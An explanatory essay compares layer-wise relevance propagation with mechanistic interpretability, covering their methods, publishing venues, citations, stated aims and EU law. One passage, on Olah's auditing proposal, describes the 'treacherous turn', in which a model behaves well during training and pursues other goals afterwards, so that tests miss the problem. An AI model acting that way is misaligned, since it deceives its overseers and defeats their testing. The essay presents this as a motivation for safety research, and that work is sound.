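# Why research on layer-wise relevance propagation and safety-motivated interpretability developed apart

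## The two research programmes and five explanations for the gap between them

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It starts from the network's output, such as the score an image classifier gives to "cat", and works backward layer by layer, dividing that score among the units that produced it until every pixel has a share. Researchers in Berlin published LRP in 2015. LRP belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the academic field that develops explanations of AI decisions, often for users, experts and regulators.

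In 2020, researchers at OpenAI began a different line of work on the internals of neural networks, now called mechanistic interpretability. Its practitioners try to reverse-engineer a trained network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Many of them hope to reduce the risks of advanced AI this way, and a community with its own workshops, forums and guides formed around that aim.

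Both groups study what happens between the layers of neural networks, yet for years they made little use of each other's work. There are five candidate explanations. The groups may have had different funders, published in different venues, or pursued different goals. Critical tests may have put people off methods like LRP. Or the two groups may not have known each other's work. Weighing these explanations requires some idea of what each group does.

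### How LRP divides up a prediction

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, often millions or billions of them, and nobody writes down what any of them is for.

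Berlin research on explaining classifiers is older than LRP. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a classifier's decision on one data point by the gradient of the class probability at that point. The gradient has one number per input feature, and the sign of each number shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability. Feature selection, the usual tool at the time, ranked features for a whole data set and could miss what mattered in one case. Their main application was drug discovery, where chemists decide how to alter a candidate compound. The gradients agreed with what chemists already knew about which molecular groups make a compound toxic.

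A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. A feature can account for much of a score even if nudging it would change little. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, went after contribution: how much of this score does each pixel account for? They call the share that a unit or pixel receives its relevance. In a linear layer, their basic rule passes relevance from a unit j down to a unit i that feeds it:

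R_i←j = (x_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here x_i is the activation of lower unit i, w_ij is the weight between i and upper unit j, z_j is the total input to j, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to j. A lower unit that supplied a third of j's input gets a third of j's relevance. The lower unit's total relevance is the sum of its shares from all the units above it.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The hidden units compute h1 = x1 + x2 = 3 and h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 = 1, and the output is 2·h1 + h2 = 7. Of that 7, h1 supplied 6 and h2 supplied 1, so those are their relevances. The next step splits each of them between the inputs:

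| Hidden unit | Relevance | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 6 · 1/3 = 2 | 6 · 2/3 = 4 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 · 2/1 = 2 | 1 · (−1)/1 = −1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The −1 in the table means that x2 lowered h2 and so reduced the output through h2. The gradient at the same point is (4, 1.5). Multiplying each entry by its input value gives 4 and 3 again. In a ReLU network of this kind, the basic rule always gives the same result as this multiplication, while other LRP rules give different results.

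Every layer in the example sums to 7: the output, then 6 + 1, then 4 + 3. This is conservation, the method's central principle, but it does not determine how the total should be divided among the inputs. Assigning all 7 to x1 would also conserve the total, yet it would explain nothing. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could count as evidence against a cat. They therefore define LRP by a set of constraints that several rules can meet.

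Conservation is also exact only under certain conditions. Most real units add a constant, the bias, to their sum, and the bias absorbs some of the relevance. Give h1 a bias of 1 and it becomes 4, the output becomes 9, and h1 holds a relevance of 8. The inputs still receive only 2 and 4 of that 8, and the other 2 goes to the bias because it supplied a quarter of the sum. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the fractions become very large. One variant of the rule adds a small stabilising number to the denominator, but this loses some relevance. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user choose how much weight each gets.

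For an image, the method usually produces a heatmap, which shows the relevance scores laid over the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses a typical colour scheme, with red for pixels that count as evidence for the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Bach and colleagues intended heatmaps to help a human expert check whether a classifier was using the right parts of an image. In some of their own heatmaps, the blue sky around an aeroplane seemed to help the classifier recognise aeroplanes, and a cat classifier responded to wood and plaster with a texture and colour like fur. *What is relevant in a text document?* also applied the method to text classifiers, giving each input variable a relevance score.

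LRP is one of many saliency methods, also called feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature mattered to one prediction. Around 2020, these methods were the main form of interpretability in computer vision.

### How the other side reads a network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth studying for their own sake. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. The essay makes three claims, which it labels speculative: networks contain understandable features, such as a detector for curves in one orientation; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits turn up in different networks.

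A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the whole network as a graph G = (V, E) of neurons and weighted connections, and defines a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) that does one coherent job. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1 uses features from earlier layers to detect wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. This arrangement can be read directly from the weights.

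That reading does not use heatmaps of particular images, and Olah and colleagues also offer a different kind of evidence. They list seven arguments for the curve detectors, including that synthetic curves make the neurons fire as expected and that rotating an image moves the activity from one detector to the next. For the most demanding argument, they set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and the resulting units largely reproduced the behaviour of the originals. They also report that some neurons are an obstacle because they respond to several unrelated things (one fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars), so every connection between two such neurons has many possible meanings at once.

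In December 2021 the programme turned to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, studied transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. It described mechanistic interpretability as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers" and gave safety as a reason for doing it, since understanding the mechanism might help people explain harmful behaviour they have already noticed and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody has yet built. The models it studied had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and all were attention layers, which move information from one word to another. The researchers found pairs of components in these models that locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

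The term "mechanistic" has since come to be used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses, from a strict one (finding the causal mechanisms inside a model) to a cultural one (any work produced by a certain community). The distinction matters for explaining the gap because two communities can grow apart even when their techniques do not.

The community's standard test of a component is activation patching, in which researchers replace the component's activation with the value it takes on another input and measure how the output changes. In the toy network above, if the other input is (1, 0), then h1 = 1 and h2 = 2 on that input. Running the original input (1, 2) with h1 forced to 1 lowers the output from 7 to 3. Forcing h2 to 2 instead raises the output to 8. So h1 matters more than h2 to the difference between these two inputs, and its effect has the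 opposite sign.

In a language model the two inputs are usually sentences. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use pairs built on a template such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", where the right next word is "Anna". The partner sentence swaps the two names throughout, so that the right answer becomes "Ben". If copying one component's activation from the partner sentence shifts the model's preference from Anna towards Ben, that component helps to settle who receives the ball. In symbols, the effect of a component n is the average over such pairs of

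L(original run, with n set to its value on the partner) − L(original run),

where L is the model's preference for one name over the other. Each component needs a run of its own, which becomes expensive in a large model. A faster estimate, attribution patching, replaces the repeated runs with gradients.

### Which inputs, or which algorithm?

The toy network shows how the two questions differ. Someone who uses LRP wants to know how much each input contributed to a particular prediction, and for (1, 2) the answer is 4 from x1 and 3 from x2. Someone who reads the weights wants to know what the network computes in general. For positive inputs, it doubles the sum of the inputs and adds a bonus of 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 whenever x2 is less than four times x1. No explanation of a single input contains that rule. At (1, 6), for instance, h2 is off, all the relevance runs through h1, and the heatmap doesn't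 show that a bonus exists. But the algorithm can be stated completely here only because the network has two hidden units. For a classifier with millions of weights, LRP still delivers an answer in one backward pass, while nobody has a complete statement of the algorithm.

The two methods also differ in their reference point. The basic LRP rule needs only the input being explained, whereas activation patching also needs a second input, and the choice of that input can change the result. Patching measures what would happen under a specific change, while LRP divides up the output that the model actually produced.

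*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from the mechanistic side, places LRP among "attributional" methods, which trace a prediction to individual inputs, and contrasts these with mechanistic work on neurons, layers and connections. This fairly describes how people used LRP, but it leaves out part of what LRP computes. The backward pass also assigns relevance to every hidden unit, such as the 6 and the 1 in the worked example. A researcher who stops at the hidden layer can rank its units without drawing a heatmap, and that ranking is close to what someone looking for a circuit wants first.

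### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Baehrens and colleagues release their gradient explanations; the journal version follows in 2010 |
| July 2015 | Bach and colleagues publish LRP |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues open the Circuits thread on image classifiers, which runs until April 2021 |
| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues carry the programme over to language models |
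| 2022 and 2024 | Berlin researchers and co-authors publish LRP rules for transformers |
| 2025 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine LRP with patching |

Researchers at TU Berlin wrote the 2025 paper with Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 Anthropic paper. It is a clear case of collaboration between the two research programmes, though it may not be the first.

The gap cannot be older than 2020, since before then there was no circuits programme for the Berlin group to overlook. For the first year or so, no technical obstacle stood between the two programmes. Bach and colleagues had already run LRP on a ready-made network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories, and the Circuits researchers were studying a network of the same general type. After the move to language models, LRP no longer fit as well, because attention and normalisation layers can break conservation, and the rules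 that repair this came only in 2022 and 2024. Some of the silence in between may therefore need no social explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

If funding caused the gap, the gap should have appeared when safety funding arrived. Teams on safety grants should not cite LRP, while teams that study the same models with other funding should, and researchers who change funders should start or stop citing it accordingly. A test of this explanation would have to count company salaries as well as philanthropic grants, because the first Circuits article had six authors, all employed by OpenAI. A test limited to grants would miss the start of the safety-motivated programme.

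The explanation based on publication venue starts from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's report that most early mechanistic research came out on blogs and forums, and that the field developed separately from other interpretability work. If venue caused the gap, citations should depend more on venue than on topic. A mechanistic paper peer-reviewed at a machine learning conference should be more likely to mention LRP than a blog post on the same subject, and the gap should shrink as the field moves into conferences. Missing citations are the main evidence of the gap, so they cannot also be its cause, except in the limited sense that authors copy reading lists from earlier papers and so repeat early omissions.

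One explanation is that the two sides had different aims and wanted different kinds of answer. If so, their statements of purpose should differ from the outset, before any grant or quarrel, and people who knew the other side's tools should decline them because they were suited to a different question. Supporters of this explanation may not welcome the implication that neither side lost much by working separately, and that experiments combining the methods should produce little. Large gains from a simple combination would mean that the aims overlapped more than the researchers supposed.

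Disputes over faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the network computes, came at the right time to help explain the gap. Saphra and Wiegreffe list critical papers on saliency methods from 2016 to 2020, and Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from such methods. But if researchers rejected LRP because of the evidence, they should have rejected only the methods that failed, and LRP should be among them. Some should also have written that this was why they avoided LRP. It already seems doubtful that mechanistic researchers distrusted all saliency methods, because they adopted some gradient methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that influential work on circuits of sparse features relied on integrated gradients, a saliency method from 2017.

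If the two sides were simply unfamiliar with each other's work, safety-motivated papers would neither cite LRP nor criticise it, each side would occasionally reinvent something the other already had, and methods would spread quickly once people from the two sides worked together. A dispute over faithfulness would instead have produced open argument. Given Olah's choice of word, complete ignorance is not credible for the founders of the Circuits thread, though they could have known saliency methods as a class and still known little about LRP. It is much more credible for later arrivals. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A student who entered the field through one of them could work for years and never encounter a method from 2015, without anyone having intended this.

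### Starting the gap and keeping it open

A cause that started the gap must have been in place by early 2020. Differences of aim and the criticism of saliency methods qualify, as does the choice of an online journal and open discussion over the established conferences, which dates from the first article. Safety grants qualify only if the records show that they reached this kind of research by then. A cause that kept the gap open could have arrived later. Funding for training programmes and junior posts could have kept it open because each new cohort would learn the same tools, and a short reading list could have had the same effect. Unfamiliarity fits best among the causes that kept the gap open, because it usually needs something else to produce it and then lasts without further help.

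An explanation may also cover only one side of the gap. Safety funding might explain why some mechanistic researchers never tried LRP, but it does not obviously explain why a Berlin group on German public money would not take up activation patching. Doubts about heatmaps also bear only on the neglect of LRP, while differences of aim, separate venues and unfamiliarity could explain why each side neglected the other's methods.

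Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a parallel split between mechanistic interpretability and the researchers who had studied the insides of language models since about 2016 and met at computational linguistics conferences. This earlier group examined neurons, attention patterns and internal representations, and sometimes intervened on the model to check a causal claim, all of which mechanistic researchers now do as well. When mechanistic researchers moved into language models, they did not engage with this group either. Saliency was a sideline for the earlier group, so criticism of saliency methods can hardly explain this second split, and a large difference in aims fits it poorly. Whatever kept those two communities apart may also have separated the Berlin group from the Circuits researchers.

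## Where each community published and whom it cited

Publishing habits could have separated the Circuits researchers from the computational linguists and the Berlin group, because both of those groups used ordinary academic channels. Bach and colleagues published LRP in PLOS ONE, a peer-reviewed journal that is free to read. A year later, Arras, Horn and colleagues presented work on explanations of this kind at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. Three of the workshop paper's five authors had also co-written the LRP paper.

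### Journals, forums and the move to conferences

The Circuits thread also started in a journal, Distill. Olah and colleagues described the thread as an experimental format for invited short articles and critical commentary, and they asked interested readers to join the research in Distill's online chat. Their essay had a DOI, the permanent identifier that citation databases use to track a publication. When the programme turned to language models, it moved to its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Elhage and colleagues gave a web address for their paper instead of a DOI, and later added a correction and a summary of follow-up research to the same page.

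LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, carried posts about both publications. One post recommended the essay by Olah and colleagues for making concrete, testable claims that a field might build on. Another, *Transformer Circuits*, announced the Anthropic paper and its accompanying YouTube videos. Nanda published *Attribution Patching*, which presents his fast estimate of activation patching, on his personal website. It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work on AI safety.

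According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely posted it on arXiv, where machine learning researchers share preprints. Some people in the safety community preferred this because they feared that publication would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Others argued for more contact with academics.

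By 2024 mechanistic researchers were using academic channels more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), posted on arXiv, examined the weak points of attribution patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) compared variants of activation patching and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in the same year that this effort had not yet reached the specialised venues for language research, partly because ACL's former rules on preprints had put people off. There was at least one exception, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which Syed, Rager and Conmy took to BlackboxNLP, the workshop that computational linguists had started in 2018 for research on the insides of language models.

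Differences in venue could have kept LRP researchers from seeing mechanistic work, but not the reverse. A Berlin researcher who followed journals and conferences would have come across little mechanistic work between the end of 2021 and mid-2023, whereas any LessWrong reader could access the LRP paper in PLOS ONE. Forum publication may still have affected what safety-motivated authors cited, since journal and conference reviewers can ask for missing references before a paper appears, while forum authors hear about them afterwards, if at all.

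Venue doesn't explain much about 2020 either. Olah had presented the ideas of the first Circuits essay in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation and AI explainability. He and his colleagues had also presented them informally at two Canadian machine learning institutes and a neuroscience centre. People who worked on explanations therefore had at least one chance to hear about circuits before the essay came out, though this doesn't show that anyone from Berlin attended.

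### What the reference lists contain

No one seems to have published a count of citations between LRP research and mechanistic interpretability. The closest study is probably *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which uses citation statistics to compare the influence of different areas of language processing, including interpretability. It also mentions a 2023 project by Jacovi, who collected a large number of explainability papers to study citation trends. Both cover much wider fields than these two.

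A proper count would take a lot of manual work. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability", they got many results unrelated to neural networks. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers whose authors did not use the mechanistic label. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field, which requires a judgement about each person.

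Citations can still be counted by hand in a small sample from the safety-motivated side: the complete reference list of *Zoom In* and the related-work discussions by Elhage and colleagues and by Nanda. Olah contributed to all three projects, so the sample provides little evidence about safety-motivated researchers outside his circle. It also doesn't show how often Berlin papers cited work on circuits.

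Authors who cite a method engage with it if they describe it, use it, test something against it or argue about it. A citation in a group of works, with no specific comment on the method, is a passing mention.

The founding essay by Olah and colleagues lists 44 references. It does not cite the LRP paper, but it does cite a related one, *PatternNet and PatternLRP* (2017), by Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both papers. Judging by its position in the list, the citation is one of about a dozen near the start of the essay that together support the remark that visualisations had revealed a rich inner world in neural networks. That would make it a passing mention, but Olah or at least one colleague knew of a paper with LRP in its title.

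Kindermans, who helped develop LRP, also criticised saliency methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe list two of his first-author papers, from 2016 and 2019, among the sceptical work on saliency published before and around the time of the Circuits thread. The researchers developing LRP and those doubting saliency methods therefore overlapped, and the Circuits researchers cited someone who did both.

*Zoom In*'s authors also had first-hand experience with saliency methods. Four of its 44 references are earlier Distill articles that each share at least one author with it. One of these, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), applied attribution methods to a network's hidden activations. Three of *Zoom In*'s six authors had worked on that article, two years before *Zoom In* proposed a different way of studying networks.

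Six of the other references concern the visual systems of animals or people, including a 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex. At least three, including the PatternLRP paper, propose ways to show which parts of an input matter to a prediction. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for advice that changed how they studied families of neurons. In the same passage, on neuroscience, they thank ten other people for comments and support. Twenty-one months later, Elhage and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others for support, comments and conversations that shaped their thinking about interpretability and safety. Neither paper's acknowledgements name any of the LRP paper's six authors.

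Elhage and colleagues focus their discussion of related work on earlier studies of attention heads, the transformer components that move information between words. They refer readers to a review for the wider literature on BERT, a Google language model, because they could not cover it adequately. They mention gradient-based attribution in an aside about induction heads, their name for the copying components in their small models.

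They argue that gradients can mislead when such a head puts nearly all its attention on one word. An attention head converts its scores into proportions with a function called softmax. In this case, small changes in the scores barely alter the proportions, so the gradient is close to zero. A gradient-based method would then give little credit to the earlier word that determined where the head attends, even though the head depends on it. By the definition above, this is engagement with gradient methods, but it does not settle anything about LRP, because only some LRP rules give the same results as gradients.

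Nanda calls his survey of related work "brief and incomplete". He briefly covers gradient-based attribution and names integrated gradients as his favourite version. He says it also works on a model's internal components, though people normally apply it to inputs. He had not seen anyone use such methods to approximate patching. He does not mention LRP in that part of the post.

### How close the formulas came

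The omission is interesting because attribution patching is so similar to LRP. Suppose a component has activation a in the run under study and a′ in the partner run, and that g is the gradient of the output with respect to this activation. Nanda estimates the effect of swapping in the partner's value as

(a′ − a) · g.

The toy network from the previous section has the output 2·h1 + h2, so the gradients for its two hidden units are 2 and 1. With (1, 2) as the input and (1, 0) as its partner, the numbers are as follows:

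| Hidden unit | a | a′ | g | Estimated effect of the swap | Estimated effect of setting the unit to 0 | LRP relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −4 | −6 | 6 |
| h2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The estimates for the swap exactly match activation patching, which changed the output from 7 to 3 and from 7 to 8. They match because this output is a linear function of the hidden units. In a real language model, the estimates would be approximations. Setting a′ to zero instead gives −6 and −1, which are the relevances LRP assigns to the two units with the signs reversed.

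Nanda describes a version of this zero case. He multiplies each entry of the attention pattern, which records how much each word attends to each other word, by its gradient. He explains the result as a linear approximation to setting the entry to zero. He calls the technique "janky" but likes it because it needs no partner sentence and quickly picked out many of the important heads in a circuit that other researchers had already mapped.

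Nanda had not simply reinvented LRP, because LRP's basic rule is not enough for some operations in transformers. But someone who had read the Berlin papers would probably have mentioned the resemblance, and might have asked whether another LRP rule would work better.

Nanda did the work at Anthropic in February and March 2022, and he thanks Olah for suggesting that he look at gradient-based approximations. Olah had set circuits apart from saliency methods two years earlier, and many of those methods rely mainly on gradients. His suggestion is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to saliency methods. He more likely thought gradients were useful for some purposes and not for others.

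### What a missing citation can mean

*From Insights to Actions* describes an earlier finding that most cited papers come from the five years before the paper that cites them. The LRP paper was less than five years old in March 2020, so its age cannot explain why *Zoom In* doesn't cite it. Of the 44 references in *Zoom In*, 32 date from 2015 or later, including eight from 2015. But LRP was almost seven years old by the time of Nanda's project, and a newcomer who read only recent papers would probably have missed it.

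Reviews also exclude whole classes of work by rule. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) aims to cover circuits and related topics such as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features that are easier to interpret. It concentrates on transformers and on work since 2018, and it excludes "purely surface-level explanations". The original LRP paper predates 2018 and studies older kinds of classifier, so the review could omit it without anyone having judged the method. Whether LRP counts as surface-level depends on whether one looks at the heatmap or at the relevance of the hidden units. The review allows exceptions for foundational and closely related work, so a reviewer who regards LRP as either could still include it.

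Some neglect between neighbouring fields is also normal. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite an analysis of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, in which more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Machine learning researchers were overlooking a large body of language research, which can be explained without any dispute over explanation methods. Showing that the gap between LRP and circuits is unusually wide would require comparing it with citation rates like these, and a sample of three works is too small for that.

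A citation can also suggest a closer connection between fields than the text supports. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the LRP paper, but only in a group of six works given as examples of saliency methods in computer vision. A database would record a link between research on LRP and the history of mechanistic interpretability, although the text discusses nothing specific to LRP.

The size of the surrounding literature also matters. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research by Räuker and colleagues, has 21 subsections. One of its authors later counted only one on circuits and four in which a significant part of the work came from the safety community. The count is crude, since a survey can divide topics more or less finely, and it is not specific to LRP. But it does show that most of the methods in the survey came from outside the safety community, so someone in that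 community could have read a good deal of outside work without reaching LRP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that "explainable AI" was by far the most common of the labels they compared in publications since 2015, so a Berlin author also had plenty to cite without leaving that field.

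## What each community said its explanations were for

Researchers' statements of purpose are a better guide to what they wanted explanations to do than their reference lists, which show only what they had read. But researchers also use introductions to persuade reviewers that the work matters, and may list benefits that had little to do with their choice of method. It is therefore useful to check these statements against how they went on to use the method.

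### Reasons for explaining one prediction

Bach and colleagues wanted heatmaps to help experts check a classifier's reasoning and find regions of an image worth studying further. They were responding to the problem that a yes-or-no answer can indicate that an image contains some structure without showing where it is or how it is arranged, which leaves an expert unable to check the reasoning behind the answer. They named medical imaging as one use, and one of the institutions behind the paper was the Charité, Berlin's university hospital.

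Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons for wanting explanations: to verify a system, to improve it, to learn from it and to comply with the law. Their example of verification is other researchers' model for predicting the risk of dying of pneumonia. It gave asthma patients with heart problems a much lower risk than healthy people. The data showed the same pattern because doctors had watched those patients closely, but a hospital that relied on the model would have had more deaths. A doctor who could see the model's reasoning would have noticed the error immediately.

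Their other reasons have less to do with danger. Explanations can help developers find a model's weaknesses or discover that two equally accurate models rely on different features. People can also learn from a system that has found something new, as Go players did from an unexpected move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Explanations matter legally too, because someone has to answer for a system's mistakes, and a customer refused a bank loan may want to know why. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) repeated the plea for explainable methods, again using medicine as an example of a field that may not accept black boxes.

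None of the four reasons concerns AI systems that might escape human control. But safety researchers would also want to catch a model like the pneumonia one, which predicted its data well yet would have harmed patients if used.

### What European law requires

Samek and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, included a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Lawyers disputed this reading, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding in itself.

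Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system has to provide them, even if another company built it.

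It is less clear when this right to an explanation starts to apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer kept this date and postponed only some obligations, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for Annex III systems, which are used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, moved to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which grants the right, depends on that annex. However, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal as delaying Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the new deadline doesn't settle when the right applies.

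An explanation of a single decision suits this kind of demand. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of −3, and LRP divides the score into +4 for her income, −5 for late payments and −2 for a short time in her job. She can see from this what counted against her and by how much. A full description of the model would be much longer, and she would still have to work out which parts of it applied to her.

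LRP explains the model's score, but the applicant has a right to an explanation of the bank's decision, which may also depend on a clerk or a fixed rule. The Act does not require LRP, and a bank could instead use a model simple enough to explain without it. The law cannot have been the original motive for LRP either, since the method is older than both regulations. But it gave the Berlin group a public reason to keep improving explanations of single decisions, and an audience that did not need to know what each neuron did.

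### Problems that nobody thought to test for

In *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah had a different user in mind, an auditor who examines a trained network for dangers its developers have missed. He divided possible safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate a known problem, or see it easily in the model's behaviour, so they can test for it and reasonably hope to correct it with human feedback. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for.

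Testing can also fail when developers do know what to worry about. A model may behave well on the kind of data it saw in training and badly elsewhere. Olah's extreme case is the "treacherous turn", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a model understands how its training works, behaves well during training, and pursues other goals once it recognises that training is over. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the model would behave well in those too.

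Olah's remedy comes from software engineering. Programmers read their code as well as test it, and reading lets them find faults that no test triggered. If researchers could reverse-engineer a network into readable algorithms, auditors could review it in much the same way.

He cites research on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, as evidence that this could work. Researchers who examined its neurons found some related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive attributes. They could also see what these neurons did. For example, one that responded to Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Work on bias usually concentrates on a few categories such as race and gender, so a test for bias might well have missed some of these attributes.

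The plan was far from complete. Olah estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30 per cent of the neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier from the Circuits thread. The largest circuit they understood had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model has.

Olah's distinction suggests a limitation of LRP, which explains a network's predictions one input at a time. If a network fails only on inputs that nobody has collected, all the available heatmaps explain successful predictions. LRP can still reveal some unknown problems, because a network can be right for the wrong reason, as the pneumonia model was, and explaining a correct prediction can expose that reason before it causes a failure.

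### Do piecemeal explanations add up?

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that the explanations produced by mainstream explainable AI (XAI) are not enough for safety. They describe mainstream XAI as a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a particular user and question. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so safety in high-stakes uses depends on predicting how it will handle new ones. They argue that this requires knowing the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts do what and how they work together, and that no number of separate explanations supplies that knowledge. In their view, researchers should instead study a network as biologists study an organism, by dividing it into parts and testing hypotheses about what each part does.

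Kästner and Crook also use the example of CLIP, which classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this, and that a heatmap highlighting the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the error by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

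CLIP's neurons give a better explanation than a heatmap would, but it is less obvious that safety required one. An airport, for example, could have seen from a heatmap with a bright patch over the label that a sticker might fool CLIP, and decided not to use it to look for weapons. The neurons also give a reason to expect the same trick to work with other objects and words, but a researcher could have discovered that by trying more labels.

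Kästner and Crook base their legal argument on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the person overseeing a high-risk system should "properly understand" its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene. They take this to require knowing how the system is organised overall. If they are right, the Act requires something closer to Olah's audit as well as explanations of single decisions. But an overseer might also learn a system's limitations from a good record of where it fails.

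They consider six objections, including the size of modern models. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, too many to inspect one by one. They reply that researchers look for patterns that recur across many parameters, and that a fairly abstract description may be enough in some cases. This reply is sensible, but it weakens the contrast with XAI, because a good summary of many heatmaps might then also be enough for some failures.

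Kästner and Crook call XAI and mechanistic interpretability complementary. They say that mechanistic researchers can use XAI methods as tools, because mechanistic work is distinguished by the coordinated way it combines methods. On this view, different aims would explain why heatmaps alone did not satisfy the Circuits researchers, but not why those researchers did not use LRP as one of their tools.

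### The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright notice

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a 2019 study from Berlin, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues set out to find flaws that don't show up in test scores. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The researchers wanted to know whether image classifiers and game-playing networks also got good results for bad reasons. Kästner and Crook cite the study among work that helps people understand "narrow aspects" of AI systems, but that description fits it badly.

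They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of system that computes statistics over small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to those statistics. The scores below are average precision in per cent, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't.

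| | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "horse" | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Average over all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |
| What LRP highlighted in one tagged horse picture | The source tag | The horse and rider |
| Effect of removing the tag | No longer recognised the horse | Almost none |

The two performed nearly equally well on horses. But about a fifth of the horse pictures came from the same online archive and had its source tag, a copyright notice, near the bottom edge. The Fisher vector classifier had learned to use the tag to identify horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. This experiment matters more than the heatmap because it confirmed a prediction about an image unlike any horse picture in the collection. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for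 years without noticing the tags.

The researchers had found the tag by looking through heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. They developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group the heatmaps for a class, so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each group.

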